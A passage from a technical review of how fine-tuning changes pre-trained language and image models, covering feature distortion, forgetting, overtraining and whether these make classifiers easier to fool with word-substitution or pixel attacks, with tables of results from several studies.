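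Razdaibiedina and colleagues repeated the probing experiment with BERT-large. They fine-tuned it on one of eight tasks, froze it, trained a linear layer for each of 12 other tasks, and averaged the scores. They also trained models on 250, 500 or 1,000 examples and ranked seven methods from 1 (best) to 7 on each of 13 tasks.

GM-5 and GM-20 in the table measure how widely the representations spread out. To compute them, Razdaibiedina and colleagues take the inner products between the representations of all pairs of inputs, find the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix, and take the geometric mean of the 5 or 20 largest. Each eigenvalue measures the spread along one direction. Three eigenvalues of 100 have a geometric mean of 100, while eigenvalues of 298, 1 and 1 have the same total but a geometric mean of only 6.7, because nearly all the variation lies along one line. The geometric mean of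 all the eigenvalues was always zero, since the representations typically occupied only about 20 dimensions.

| Method | Mean probe score | GM-5 | GM-20 | Average rank, 250 examples | Average rank, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, corrected optimiser | 39.4 | 396 | 14 | 5.62 | 5.69 |
| Noise added to embeddings | 41.7 | 481 | 18 | 4.92 | 4.00 |
| Penalty on changes to weights | 43.2 | 484 | 20 | 4.62 | 3.62 |
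| Top layers reset at random | 44.0 | 425 | 13 | 3.00 | 3.54 |
| R3F | 38.5 | 397 | 13 | 4.04 | 4.62 |
| REPINA, strict | 48.1 | 584 | 22 | 2.50 | 2.69 |
| REPINA, looser | 47.1 | 463 | 13 | 3.31 | 3.85 |

Strict REPINA did best on every measure, but R3F's advantage in the original probes did not reappear, and its mean score was slightly below that of ordinary fine-tuning. Razdaibiedina and colleagues used a different model, capped seven of the 13 training sets at 10,000 examples and did not tune the learning rate for each method, and any of these could explain the difference. The table shows which methods preserve more, but it has no row for BERT before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much ordinary fine-tuning destroys.

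The spread of the representations is a doubtful measure of collapse, because doubling every representation quadruples every eigenvalue without adding information. The same weakness rules out distance as a measure. The looser version of REPINA had a slightly lower GM-20 than ordinary fine-tuning, but its probe score was nearly eight points higher.

The few-shot ranks mostly fit the idea that preserving features matters when data is scarce. The exception is resetting the top layers, which discards their pre-trained features yet ranked second only to strict REPINA with 250 examples. It also gave better probe scores than ordinary fine-tuning. The features in the top layers may be so specialised for predicting words that a new task is better off without them, as Zhang and colleagues suggested when they explained unstable fine-tuning. The results for strict REPINA also fit this explanation, because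 it worked best on small training sets when it protected layer 5 of BERT-large's 24 layers, and on large ones when it protected layer 20.

In the main comparison, which used 2,490 to 67,349 training examples per task, REPINA beat the other methods on 10 of 13 tasks. Its looser version scored an average of 2.0 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on seven GLUE tasks and 4.5 points higher on the other six. Most of the 4.5-point gain comes from SciTail, where ordinary fine-tuning scored 71.6 and the looser version scored 94.8. The average gain on the other five tasks is 0.8 points. Four of the remaining methods, including the one that resets the top layers, also scored above 93 on SciTail, so ordinary fine-tuning probably had some other problem on that task.

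Razdaibiedina and colleagues also trained models on 200 examples per class and tested them on reviews from a different source. Strict REPINA raised accuracy from 87.8% to 88.9% for models trained on IMDB and tested on SST-2, and by 0.4 to 1.1 points for three other pairs of training and test sets.

The probe results only weakly suggest that fine-tuning on less data leaves less useful representations. Of the eight tasks, RTE had the fewest training examples (2,490), and ordinary fine-tuning on it left the least useful representations, with a mean probe score of 32.0. But SciCite, a citation-classification task with the next-smallest training set (7,320 examples), had nearly the highest score, 43.9. The scores come from different tasks rather than different amounts of data for the same task, so they can't isolate the effect of data size.

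### How a new output layer distorts old features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, show with a simple model how fine-tuning can do damage even if the pre-trained features are perfect. Their model computes

f(x) = vᵀBx,

where the matrix B turns an input x into a shorter vector of features, and the head v turns the features into a score. Pre-training supplies B. The head is new and starts at random or at zero. When the model trains on an example with the correct score y, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the features by

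B ← B + 2η (y − f(x)) v xᵀ.

An untrained head makes large errors, which cause large changes to B while the head is still learning. But as with the linear classifier that had more weights than examples, these changes have no effect along any direction u perpendicular to every training input x, because xᵀu = 0. The features therefore change only along directions present in the training data, and Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

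We can turn their two-dimensional illustration into an example about words. Suppose the input is two numbers, the counts of "terrible" and "dreadful" in a review, and each occurrence of either word adds 1 to the correct negativity score. Pre-training has produced one feature that gives each word a weight of 1. The fine-tuning reviews contain "terrible" but never "dreadful".

1. The head starts at 0, so the model gives every review a score of 0. On a review with one "terrible", the error is 1.
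2. Training raises both the head v and the feature's weight for "terrible", b. The head grows in proportion to b, and b in proportion to the head, so with very small steps b² − v² keeps its initial value of 1.
3. Training ends when vb = 1, because "terrible" then gets the correct score. Together with b² − v² = 1, this gives v ≈ 0.79 and b ≈ 1.27.
4. The feature's weight for "dreadful" is still 1. A review with one "dreadful" therefore scores 0.79 × 1 = 0.79 instead of 1.

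Before fine-tuning, the two words were interchangeable. Afterwards, replacing "terrible" with "dreadful" lowers the score by about a fifth. The result depends on where the head starts:

| Training method | Final head | Final weight of "terrible" | Score for "terrible" | Score for "dreadful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the head only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Train everything, head starts at 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
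| Train everything, head starts at 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.82 |
| Train the head first, then everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All four models fit the training reviews perfectly, so training accuracy does not reveal the distortion. Stopping early does not help, because the score for "dreadful" is correct only when the head equals 1, and the head never takes that value in either of the two distorted models. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for any number of features. To be right on unseen directions, the head must come close to its ideal value. If it has to change a lot to get there, the features for the training directions also change a lot, and the model then gets inputs in those directions wrong. The error therefore has a lower bound throughout training, and this bound grows with the error in the initial head. Training the head first on frozen features, then fine-tuning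 the whole model (LP-FT, for linear probing then fine-tuning), avoids the problem because hardly any error is left to change the features.

A small dataset makes this worse by leaving more directions unchanged. With 500 reviews and 30,000 different words, at least 29,500 directions keep their old features. Many ordinary test reviews will contain words that fine-tuning didn't affect. Kumar and colleagues note that with a very small training set, even new inputs from the same source may fall outside the directions the set covers. They cite work on image classifiers in which training only the head could outperform full fine-tuning when there were very few examples. With more than 30 examples per class, full fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets.

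However, fine-tuning on less data does not necessarily move the features further. In the word example, b ends at 1.27 whether "terrible" occurs in ten training reviews or ten thousand. A smaller dataset leaves the features of more words unchanged, but how far the others move depends on the initial head.

### Distortion in real networks

Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on image classifiers. They trained on one kind of image and tested on both that kind and a different one. For example, they trained on sketches and also tested on paintings, or trained on satellite photographs of North America and also tested on satellite photographs of Africa and Europe. The averages cover six training sets and ten test sets whose images differ in kind from the training images.

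| Training method | Same kind of image | Different kind of image |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning made the models better at the kind of image they had trained on and worse at others. As the theory predicts, stopping early did not solve this problem. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate that worked best on the shifted images, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3% accuracy on them, compared with 67.1% for training the head alone.

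These datasets ranged from about 20,000 images to more than a million, so distortion does not require scarce data. The smallest, DomainNet, showed by far the largest gap on shifted images (55.5% for full fine-tuning against 79.7% when only the head was trained), but it also involved a different kind of shift from the others.

Full fine-tuning did better than training the head alone in two situations that the theory allows for. In the first, the test set was built to closely resemble the training set, and full fine-tuning scored 92.3% against 82.7% for training the head alone. In the second, the pre-trained model was weaker and its features needed correcting. Changing a language model's features may likewise help more than it hurts when those features are poor for the task.

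Measurements inside the networks support the theory only in part. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning changed the features of familiar kinds of image by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar kinds by 0.0167. The features of familiar images changed more, as predicted, but only slightly more, whereas in the linear model the features of inputs outside the training directions do not change at all. A deep network applies the same layers to every input, so training on one kind of image also changes the features of others. Likewise, an update to a language model prompted by "terrible" also alters the layers that process "dreadful". Training the head first reduced the change in both sets of image features by more than 90%.

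### Longer pre-training can make a model easier to damage

More pre-training can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, an effect that Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with one billion parameters, from different points in its pre-training to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on several standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

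The versions came from a single training run in which the learning rate fell over time, so they differed in learning rate as well as in number of tokens. To avoid this, Springer and colleagues pre-trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise harmed its ability to predict ordinary web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more harm to models that had trained longer.

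They explain this with another two-layer linear network, which learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the loss by σ². But each new feature also gives noise another way to do harm. If every weight receives noise with variance γ² and the data has d dimensions, the extra harm is 2dγ²σ, so the net change in the loss of the noisy model is about

(2dγ² − σ)σ.

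If 2dγ² is 0.5, a feature of strength 1 lowers the noisy model's loss by 0.5, but one of strength 0.4 raises it by 0.04. Pre-training learns weak features last, so beyond some point further training makes the noisy model worse even while the original model improves.

A lower learning rate can prevent the damage, but it may also keep the model from learning the new task well. When Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each small model, longer pre-training still eventually hurt performance on the new task when that task was RTE or question classification. The seven-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline with up to 3 trillion tokens of pre-training, so the effect may depend on model size or appear only later in training. All these experiments concern sensitivity to changes in the weights. Like sharpness, this need not match sensitivity to changes in the input.

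### Much of the information survives

Probes for grammar and meaning show milder damage. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned BERT-base on three tasks: MNLI, SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage) and dependency parsing (working out which words in a sentence depend on which). They froze each model and trained a small neural network to predict linguistic labels from its representations. The table gives the score for BERT before fine-tuning and the change afterwards, with the change for a randomly initialised network as a comparison.

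| Information | Before | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −13.6 |
| Phrase types | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 | −12.9 |
| Who did what to whom | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 | −15.0 |
| Relations between entities | 79.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 | −40.5 |

Most of the losses are small, and many are no larger than the variation of about 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs. Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not cause catastrophic forgetting of linguistic features.

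They also compared the original and fine-tuned models layer by layer. In each model, they measured how similar the representations of 5,000 words in context were to each other, then how well these similarities agreed between the two models. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the agreement on Wikipedia text was still 0.84 (1 would mean no change) in the second-to-last layer. Fine-tuning on SQuAD changed little below the eighth of BERT's 12 layers, while fine-tuning on parsing changed the model from the fourth or fifth layer up. Freezing the lower layers during fine-tuning hardly affected accuracy on MNLI until the last two were frozen too.

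Fine-tuning changed the representations of MNLI and SQuAD texts much more than those of Wikipedia sentences. Merchant and colleagues interpret this as a sign that fine-tuning is conservative, because the model processes text unlike the fine-tuning data much as it did before. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, the same pattern is the problem, because the new output layer is trained on the changed representations and may produce wrong outputs when given unchanged ones.

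These results conflict less with the probes for collapse than they seem to. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a single linear layer, which can use information only in a simple form, while Merchant and colleagues' small network can recover information that fine-tuning has scrambled but not erased. The tasks also differ, and recovering a word's part of speech may be easier than judging whether one sentence follows from another. MNLI and SQuAD each have more than 100,000 examples, so the small losses may not carry over to a model fine-tuned with many passes over a few hundred.

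Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, grouped the representations of inputs by label and measured the distances between the groups. Fine-tuning pushed the groups apart, which makes them easier to separate, but largely kept their relative positions, so Zhou and Srikumar describe the upper layers as only "slightly" changed.

They did find a form of overfitting. In a small version of BERT, they measured how well the distances between groups in the training set correlated with those in the test set. On a task about the functions of prepositions, the correlation fell from 0.82 before fine-tuning to 0.44 after, and accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.1%. The correlation also fell on the other three tasks where they measured it, though accuracy on those rose slightly. The features had partly adapted to the particular training examples, but usually not enough to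 hurt performance on ordinary text.

Information that survives fine-tuning may not affect the model's answers. Merchant and colleagues point out that fine-tuned models often rely on crude cues, such as how many words two sentences share, even though probes can recover the syntax from their representations. A model may therefore be easy to fool because it does not use features it retains from pre-training.

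## Does losing pre-trained features make a model easier to attack?

Helping a model retain its pre-trained features can make it harder to fool, but the gains are much smaller than those from adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked inputs. For text models, Dong and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of forgetting on robustness, but they report attack results for their remedy for forgetting only when it is combined with adversarial training.

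### Why adversarial fine-tuning might forget more

Adversarial fine-tuning is adversarial training that starts from a pre-trained model. For each training text x, Dong and colleagues search the permitted synonym substitutions for the altered text x̂ that most changes the model's predictions. To search with gradients, they let each altered word be a weighted average of its synonyms' embeddings. They then update the model to reduce

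−log q(y|x) + β KL(q(·|x) ‖ q(·|x̂)),

where q gives the label probabilities, y is the correct label, and the KL divergence measures how far the substitutions shift the prediction. On IMDB they set β to 10. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on the original review and 0.70 on the altered one, the ordinary loss is 0.05 and the weighted divergence is 2.0. Training on such a review therefore mostly teaches the model to resist substitutions.

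Dong and colleagues argue that adversarial fine-tuning makes a model forget more than ordinary fine-tuning does. Altered texts differ from the pre-training corpus, so the model's parameters have to move further from their pre-trained values to handle them. Adversarial fine-tuning also needs several times as many updates. On IMDB, they found that the distance between the fine-tuned and pre-trained parameters grew throughout training and ended up larger when β was larger.

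The distance the parameters moved is weak evidence of forgetting, as is the distance between old and new representations. The parameters also moved furthest in the runs with the largest β, which put the most weight on robustness. This fits badly with the idea that moving away from the pre-trained model makes a classifier fragile. Dong and colleagues make the narrower claim that an adversarially trained model would be even more robust if it forgot less.

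### How RIFT retains pre-trained information

Two older methods for reducing forgetting keep the parameters close to their pre-trained values. Pre-trained weight decay adds a penalty that grows with the distance between the current and pre-trained weights. At every training step, Mixout swaps each parameter for its pre-trained value with probability m. Dong and colleagues set m to 0.6, so on average 60% of the parameters had their pre-trained values at any step.

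Their own method, RIFT (robust informative fine-tuning), preserves information in the representations instead. Let S be the representation of a text in the model being fine-tuned, T its representation in the frozen pre-trained model, and Y its label. RIFT tries to make S informative about both Y and T. The mutual information splits into two parts:

I(S; Y, T) = I(S; Y) + I(S; T | Y).

Training with the ordinary classification loss already increases I(S; Y). The other part, I(S; T | Y), measures how much information S contains about the pre-trained representation once we know the label. If a model kept only sentiment, it would represent all positive reviews identically, and this part would be zero. To make it large, the model must also retain differences among positive reviews, such as topic or style.

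RIFT uses a matching task that gives a lower bound on I(S; T | Y):

1. Draw N texts with the same label and find the altered version of each.
2. Compute the fine-tuned model's representation of each altered text and the pre-trained model's representation of each original.
3. Project the representations through small networks and measure the cosine similarity between each altered text and every original. Divide the similarities by 0.2 and apply softmax to get the probability of each match.
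4. Update the model to raise the probability of the correct matches.

Suppose there are eight texts, and an altered text has a similarity of 0.9 to its own original and 0.5 to each of the other seven. The probability of the correct match is then e^4.5 / (e^4.5 + 7e^2.5), or about 0.51. The bound is log 8 plus the average log probability of a correct match, so it would be about 1.4 if all eight texts had this probability, compared with a maximum of 2.1. If all the similarities were equal, the probability would be 1/8 and the bound would be zero.

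Each match is restricted to texts with the same label because the matching task spreads representations apart, and spreading all of them evenly would make it harder to separate positive reviews from negative ones. When Dong and colleagues removed the restriction, BERT's accuracy on IMDB under the Genetic attack fell from 77.2% to 76.1%.

### What retention added

Dong and colleagues attacked each model on 1,000 IMDB test reviews. The table gives their results for BERT-base.

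| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Genetic attack | Accuracy under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93.1% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 78.1% | 74.8% | 68.3% |
| Adversarial, with pre-trained weight decay | 76.6% | 73.9% | 69.1% |
| Adversarial, with Mixout | 77.8% | 75.4% | 68.8% |
| RIFT | 78.3% | 77.2% | 70.1% |

(Dong and colleagues also give 74.6% as the clean accuracy of adversarial fine-tuning. That is lower than its accuracy under the Genetic attack, which would be impossible on the same reviews, so the table uses the 78.1% from their test of RIFT's settings.)

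Adversarial fine-tuning raised accuracy under the Genetic attack by 36.7 points, and RIFT's retention term added another 2.4. Under the PWWS attack, the two gains were 27.6 and 1.8 points. The older remedies, weight decay and Mixout, hardly helped. Weight decay slightly lowered accuracy under one attack and slightly raised it under the other, while Mixout raised it by about half a point under each.

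Adversarial fine-tuning also helped more than retaining pre-trained features in the other experiments. With RoBERTa-base on IMDB, adversarial fine-tuning gained 28.2 points under the Genetic attack, while retention gained 3.2. With BERT on SNLI, adversarial fine-tuning gained 35.6 points and retention gained 1.8.

The gain from retention is probably real, since it appeared for both models, on both datasets and under both attacks. It also appeared at several settings of α, the weight on the retention term. On IMDB, accuracy under the Genetic attack was 74.8% with α at 0, 76.5% at 0.05, 77.2% at 0.1 and 76.2% at 0.3. Robustness fell when α was raised too far, and Dong and colleagues suggest that training then puts too little weight on the task itself.

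If ordinary fine-tuning made BERT fragile mainly by erasing robust features, preserving those features should recover much of the lost robustness without adversarial training. Dong and colleagues tried the retention term with ordinary fine-tuning but reported only clean accuracy, which rose by about 0.3 points for RoBERTa on IMDB. They attribute the small gain to ordinary fine-tuning causing less forgetting than adversarial fine-tuning. If so, the ordinarily fine-tuned models forgot less but were much easier to fool, so forgetting cannot explain why they were less robust than the adversarially fine-tuned ones.

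The 2.4 points may not come entirely from retention. RIFT's matching task gives the fine-tuned model the altered review and the pre-trained model the original, then trains the fine-tuned model to represent its version much as the pre-trained model represents the original. The task therefore rewards both retaining old information and ignoring substitutions. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving both models the original review and using only the ordinary adversarial loss to train resistance to substitutions.

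These experiments also do not test the effect of scarce data. Dong and colleagues kept the dataset sizes fixed, with 25,000 training reviews in IMDB and about 550,000 training pairs in SNLI. The results show that retaining pre-trained information can make adversarial fine-tuning work a little better on large datasets, but the benefit might be larger or smaller with 500 examples.

### Evidence from CLIP

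Researchers can attack CLIP, the image model pre-trained on captioned pictures, both before and after fine-tuning, a test that is difficult with BERT. CLIP needs no new output layer because it classifies an image by comparing the image's features with those of a sentence for each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog".

In *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Wang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on TinyImageNet, a collection of small labelled photographs, and tested it on that collection and 15 others. Their attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. They added two terms to the adversarial fine-tuning loss, one at a time. The first keeps the model's predictions on attacked images close to those of the original CLIP. The second keeps them close to the model's own predictions on the clean versions.

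| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 60.0% | 17.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.8% | 13.8% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 47.0% | 27.0% |
| Adversarial, kept close to original CLIP | 58.3% | 28.4% |
| Adversarial, kept close to original CLIP and to clean predictions | 55.7% | 32.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, as the forgetting explanation predicts. The drop in clean accuracy accounts for only about 1.5 points of the 3.6-point drop in accuracy under attack. The original CLIP lost 71% of its clean accuracy when attacked and the fine-tuned one lost 75%, so fine-tuning also made the model slightly easier to fool.

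Keeping the model close to the original CLIP raised clean accuracy by 11.3 points but accuracy under attack by only 1.5. Training it to make matching predictions on attacked and clean images then added another 3.6 points under attack and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6. Staying close to CLIP thus mainly preserved performance on ordinary images, while most of the extra robustness came from matching predictions. RIFT's retention term combines both effects, so much of its gain may also come from matching predictions.

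Results from a stronger attack suggest that CLIP had little robustness to lose. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the original model with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, and allowed the same tiny pixel changes. Its average accuracy over 14 datasets fell from 62.0% to 0.05%. The 17.4% that Wang and colleagues found for the original model came from a weaker attack, and they measured only 1.7% under AutoAttack.

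Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on a million attacked images with captions from the web, using the same kind of loss as in CLIP's pre-training. The model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 34.9%, compared with 32.2% for standard adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet's labelled images. A penalty on changes to the image features then raised clean accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5% but left accuracy under attack almost unchanged, at 35.0%. A penalty on changes to the predictions raised accuracy under attack to 37.4% but slightly lowered clean accuracy. Each penalty measured change from both the original CLIP and the model's response to clean images, so we can't tell from this experiment which comparison mattered.

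A language model's features may be more robust to synonym substitutions than CLIP's features are to pixel changes, because synonyms appear in similar contexts in the pre-training text. But if the language model's features aren't robust either, retaining them can't do much to protect the model from attack.

### Memorising attacked texts

Overfitting is also part of the small-data explanation, and adversarially trained language models do overfit. In *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu and Rao (2023) trained BERT-base on the film-review sentences of SST-2 for up to 100 epochs, using FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT, three forms of adversarial training that shift the embeddings. They then attacked the models with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches for the most damaging small shift.

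The loss on attacked training sentences fell to almost zero within a few epochs, while the loss on attacked test sentences rose as training went on. This is robust overfitting, which researchers had already found in image classifiers. To check whether the models had memorised the attacked sentences, Zhu and Rao attacked the training set again from new random starting points. The models still classified most of these sentences correctly. Accuracy fell sharply only when the search ran for more than about ten steps and so produced larger shifts than those used in training. Zhu and Rao conclude that the models had memorised their attacked training data and adapted to one strength of attack.

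Dropout and weight decay, two common remedies for overfitting, did little to help. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. At moderate rates it did not stop test loss from rising, and at rates of 0.7 or more it stopped the rise only by keeping accuracy low. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, did not stop the rise at any strength that kept the model accurate.

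Flooding worked better. It stops the training loss from falling far below a chosen level b by replacing the loss J₀ with

J = |J₀ − b| + b.

As long as J₀ is above b, J equals J₀ and training proceeds as usual. When J₀ drops below b, the sign of the gradient flips and the next update pushes J₀ back up. With b = 0.1, for example, a J₀ of 0.04 gives a J of 0.16. A loss of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 0.90 for the correct label, so the model never becomes nearly certain about all of its training data. With this setting, the loss on attacked test sentences stayed low and accuracy under PGD improved.

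The benefit did not carry over reliably to word substitution. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler for BERT on SST-2 and for DeBERTa-v3 on AG News, a set of news items in four categories.

| Training method | SST-2 | SST-2 with flooding | AG News | AG News with flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 7.0% | 4.1% to 7.5% | 12.6% | not reported |
| FreeLB | 8.9% | 11.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% |
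| TAVAT | 14.6% | 11.2% | 25.6% | 21.1% |
| InfoBERT | 6.3% | 6.8% | 27.5% | 29.5% |

Flooding helped FreeLB and InfoBERT but hurt TAVAT on both datasets. Zhu and Rao see this as a gap between resisting shifted embeddings and resisting altered words. A model can therefore overfit less against one kind of attack and become easier to fool with another.

The top row is most relevant to the small-data explanation because it covers ordinary fine-tuning without adversarial training. Zhu and Rao kept the dataset fixed and used flooding to limit how closely BERT could fit it, testing three flooding levels between 0.0125 and 0.05. Accuracy under TextFooler attack was 4.9%, 7.5% and 4.1%, compared with 7.0% without flooding. *Flooding-X* (2022) had reported that flooding alone makes BERT more robust, but Zhu and Rao could not reproduce this result.

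If overfitting made BERT fragile on SST-2, limiting it should have helped. But clean accuracy stayed between 91.8% and 92.0% in all four cases, so there may have been little harmful overfitting to remove. SST-2 has 67,349 training sentences, and the same test would be much more informative with only a few hundred, where BERT can quickly fit every label.

### An extra round of fine-tuning

In their gender-bias experiment, Turbal and colleagues fine-tuned models on 600 target examples, with or without an earlier epoch on 12,000 related ones. The experiment was part of a larger study on detecting hate speech, political bias and gender bias. For each of these three tasks, the optional earlier stage could use either of the other two. They attacked every model with both TextFooler and A2T, which gave 12 comparisons for each of ten models. They used full fine-tuning for the seven smaller models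 and LoRA for the three largest.

The table shows how often the extra stage raised the attack success rate, and gives the average success rate over the three tasks and two attacks.

| Model | Parameters | Comparisons in which attacks succeeded more often | Success rate, 600 examples only | Success rate, extra stage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 11 of 12 | 46.5% | 53.0% |
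| BERT-large | 340 million | 9 of 12 | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 12 of 12 | 41.5% | 49.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 8 of 12 | 40.6% | 44.7% |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 10 of 12 | 43.9% | 48.8% |
| GPT-2-medium | 345 million | 11 of 12 | 40.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-2-large | 762 million | 6 of 12 | 44.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2-XL (LoRA) | 1.5 billion | 9 of 12 | 49.5% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 2B (LoRA) | 2 billion | 7 of 12 | 55.9% | 56.6% |
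| Phi-2 (LoRA) | 2.7 billion | 5 of 12 | 50.0% | 48.8% |

The extra stage made attacks succeed more often in 88 of the 120 comparisons. By model, the share of comparisons with an increase ranged from 41.7% for Phi-2 to 100% for RoBERTa-base. For GPT-2 on gender bias, the average success rate rose from 39.7% to 47.8%, a relative rise of 20.4%, while clean accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.1%. (Turbal and colleagues attribute this result to the hate speech task in their discussion, but their results table lists it under gender bias.) Changes in clean accuracy do not explain the overall pattern. Averaged over the three tasks, BERT-base's clean accuracy changed by about 0.1 percentage points, while the success rate of attacks on it rose by 6.5 points.

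This result fits poorly with the small-data explanation. Models trained on only 600 labelled examples were usually harder to fool than those trained on 12,600. If the main problem were that 600 examples contain too little variety, another 12,000 texts about bias should have helped, or at least not hurt. However, the extra examples came from a different task, so the comparison does not show that more data for the target task would also make models easier to fool.

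Forgetting is a more plausible cause of fragility when a model is fine-tuned twice, because it has more opportunity to lose what it learned in pre-training. Turbal and colleagues mention catastrophic forgetting as a possible cause, along with "false memories" and misleading cues learned in the first round, but they did not test any of these. They could have tested for forgetting by probing the representations after each round and checking whether the models that lost the most were also the easiest to attack.

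They also conclude that larger models withstand the extra stage better. Within the BERT and RoBERTa families, the larger version got worse less often. The trend is less clear for GPT-2, where the XL version got worse in more comparisons than the large one. The XL version was trained with LoRA and the large one was not, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of the training method.

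In a separate experiment, Turbal and colleagues measured forgetting directly. They trained BERT on hate speech, then political bias, then gender bias, and tested it on each task right after training on that task and again at the end. By the end, clean accuracy on hate speech had fallen from 78.1% to 69.9%, so the model had forgotten part of that task. But the A2T attack's success rate had also fallen, from 30.6% to 21.6%. On political bias, clean accuracy fell from 69.5% to 62.4% and the attack's success rate from 34.3% to 29.7%.

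Forgetting probably did not make BERT more robust. Its accuracy under attack on hate speech was nearly the same before and after forgetting, at 54.3% and 55.0%. Most of the inputs it stopped classifying correctly were probably ones an attacker could already flip, so those left for the second attack were harder to flip. The success rate is also noisy. On gender bias, the last task, it rose from 30.5% to 33.1% between the two tests, although there should have been no training between them. Still, these results give no sign that forgetting a task makes the remaining correct answers easier to flip.

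Even if forgetting and fragility occur together, one need not cause the other. Li and Fang (2024), in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, report a direct link between how flat a language model's loss is around its weights and how much the model forgets. They reduced forgetting with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for flat regions. If a sharper loss also makes a model more sensitive to changes in its input, it would contribute to both forgetting and fragility, and restoring the lost features would not make the model robust.

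## Do small datasets teach models shortcuts that attackers can use?

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training set but does not determine it in general. A model whose answers depend on a shortcut can be easy to fool, even if it keeps the general features it learned in pre-training. Small datasets contain more shortcuts that arise by chance. However, the best-documented shortcuts come from how people wrote or collected the data, and they persist in training sets with hundreds of thousands of examples.

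### A word that predicts the label by chance

Suppose half of the reviews in a training set are positive, and the word "seaside" has nothing to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. If the word appears in four reviews, the probability that all four are positive is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. If it appears in 40 reviews, the probability that all 40 are positive is (1/2)⁴⁰, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion. Even the probability that at least 30 of the 40 are positive is only about 1 in 900.

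A training set contains many such words. Among 800 irrelevant words that each occur in four reviews, about 50 will appear only in positive reviews and another 50 only in negative ones. Nothing in the training data distinguishes these words from real signs of sentiment. Every positive review containing "seaside" raises the word's weight, and no negative review lowers it.

An attacker can use this weight without knowing where it came from. For example, a simple classifier that adds up word weights might score "a dull coastal drama" at −1.0, which gives "positive" a probability of 27%. If "coastal" has a weight of zero and "seaside" a weight of 1.5, replacing "coastal" with "seaside" raises the score to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. The sentence still criticizes the drama, and TextFooler's search would find this substitution.

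More data helps less than the calculation suggests. A word that appears in 1% of reviews occurs about four times in 400 reviews and 40 times in 4,000, so it stops being a chance cue. But the 4,000 reviews also contain rarer words that occur only four times, and the chance cues are now among these. Few ordinary inputs contain such words, but an attacker can deliberately pick them. Pre-training should reduce the problem if it gave "seaside" and "coastal" similar representations.

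Developers cannot easily find chance cues by counting words. *Competency Problems* (2021) assumes that no single word should reveal the label in a language-understanding task, and tests each word for a correlation with the labels. The more words the test checks, the more evidence it needs to flag each one. With 10,000 words and a 1% risk of any false alarm, a word that appears only in positive reviews must occur about 20 times before the test flags it. Most chance cues in a few hundred reviews would be too rare to flag.

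### Word overlap as a shortcut

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied a shortcut that does not depend on chance. They suspected that models trained on the sentence pairs in MNLI judge that the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis) whenever the premise contains all the hypothesis's words. In the MNLI training set, they found 2,158 pairs in which this rule gives the right answer and 261 in which it gives the wrong one. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle those with another shortcut.

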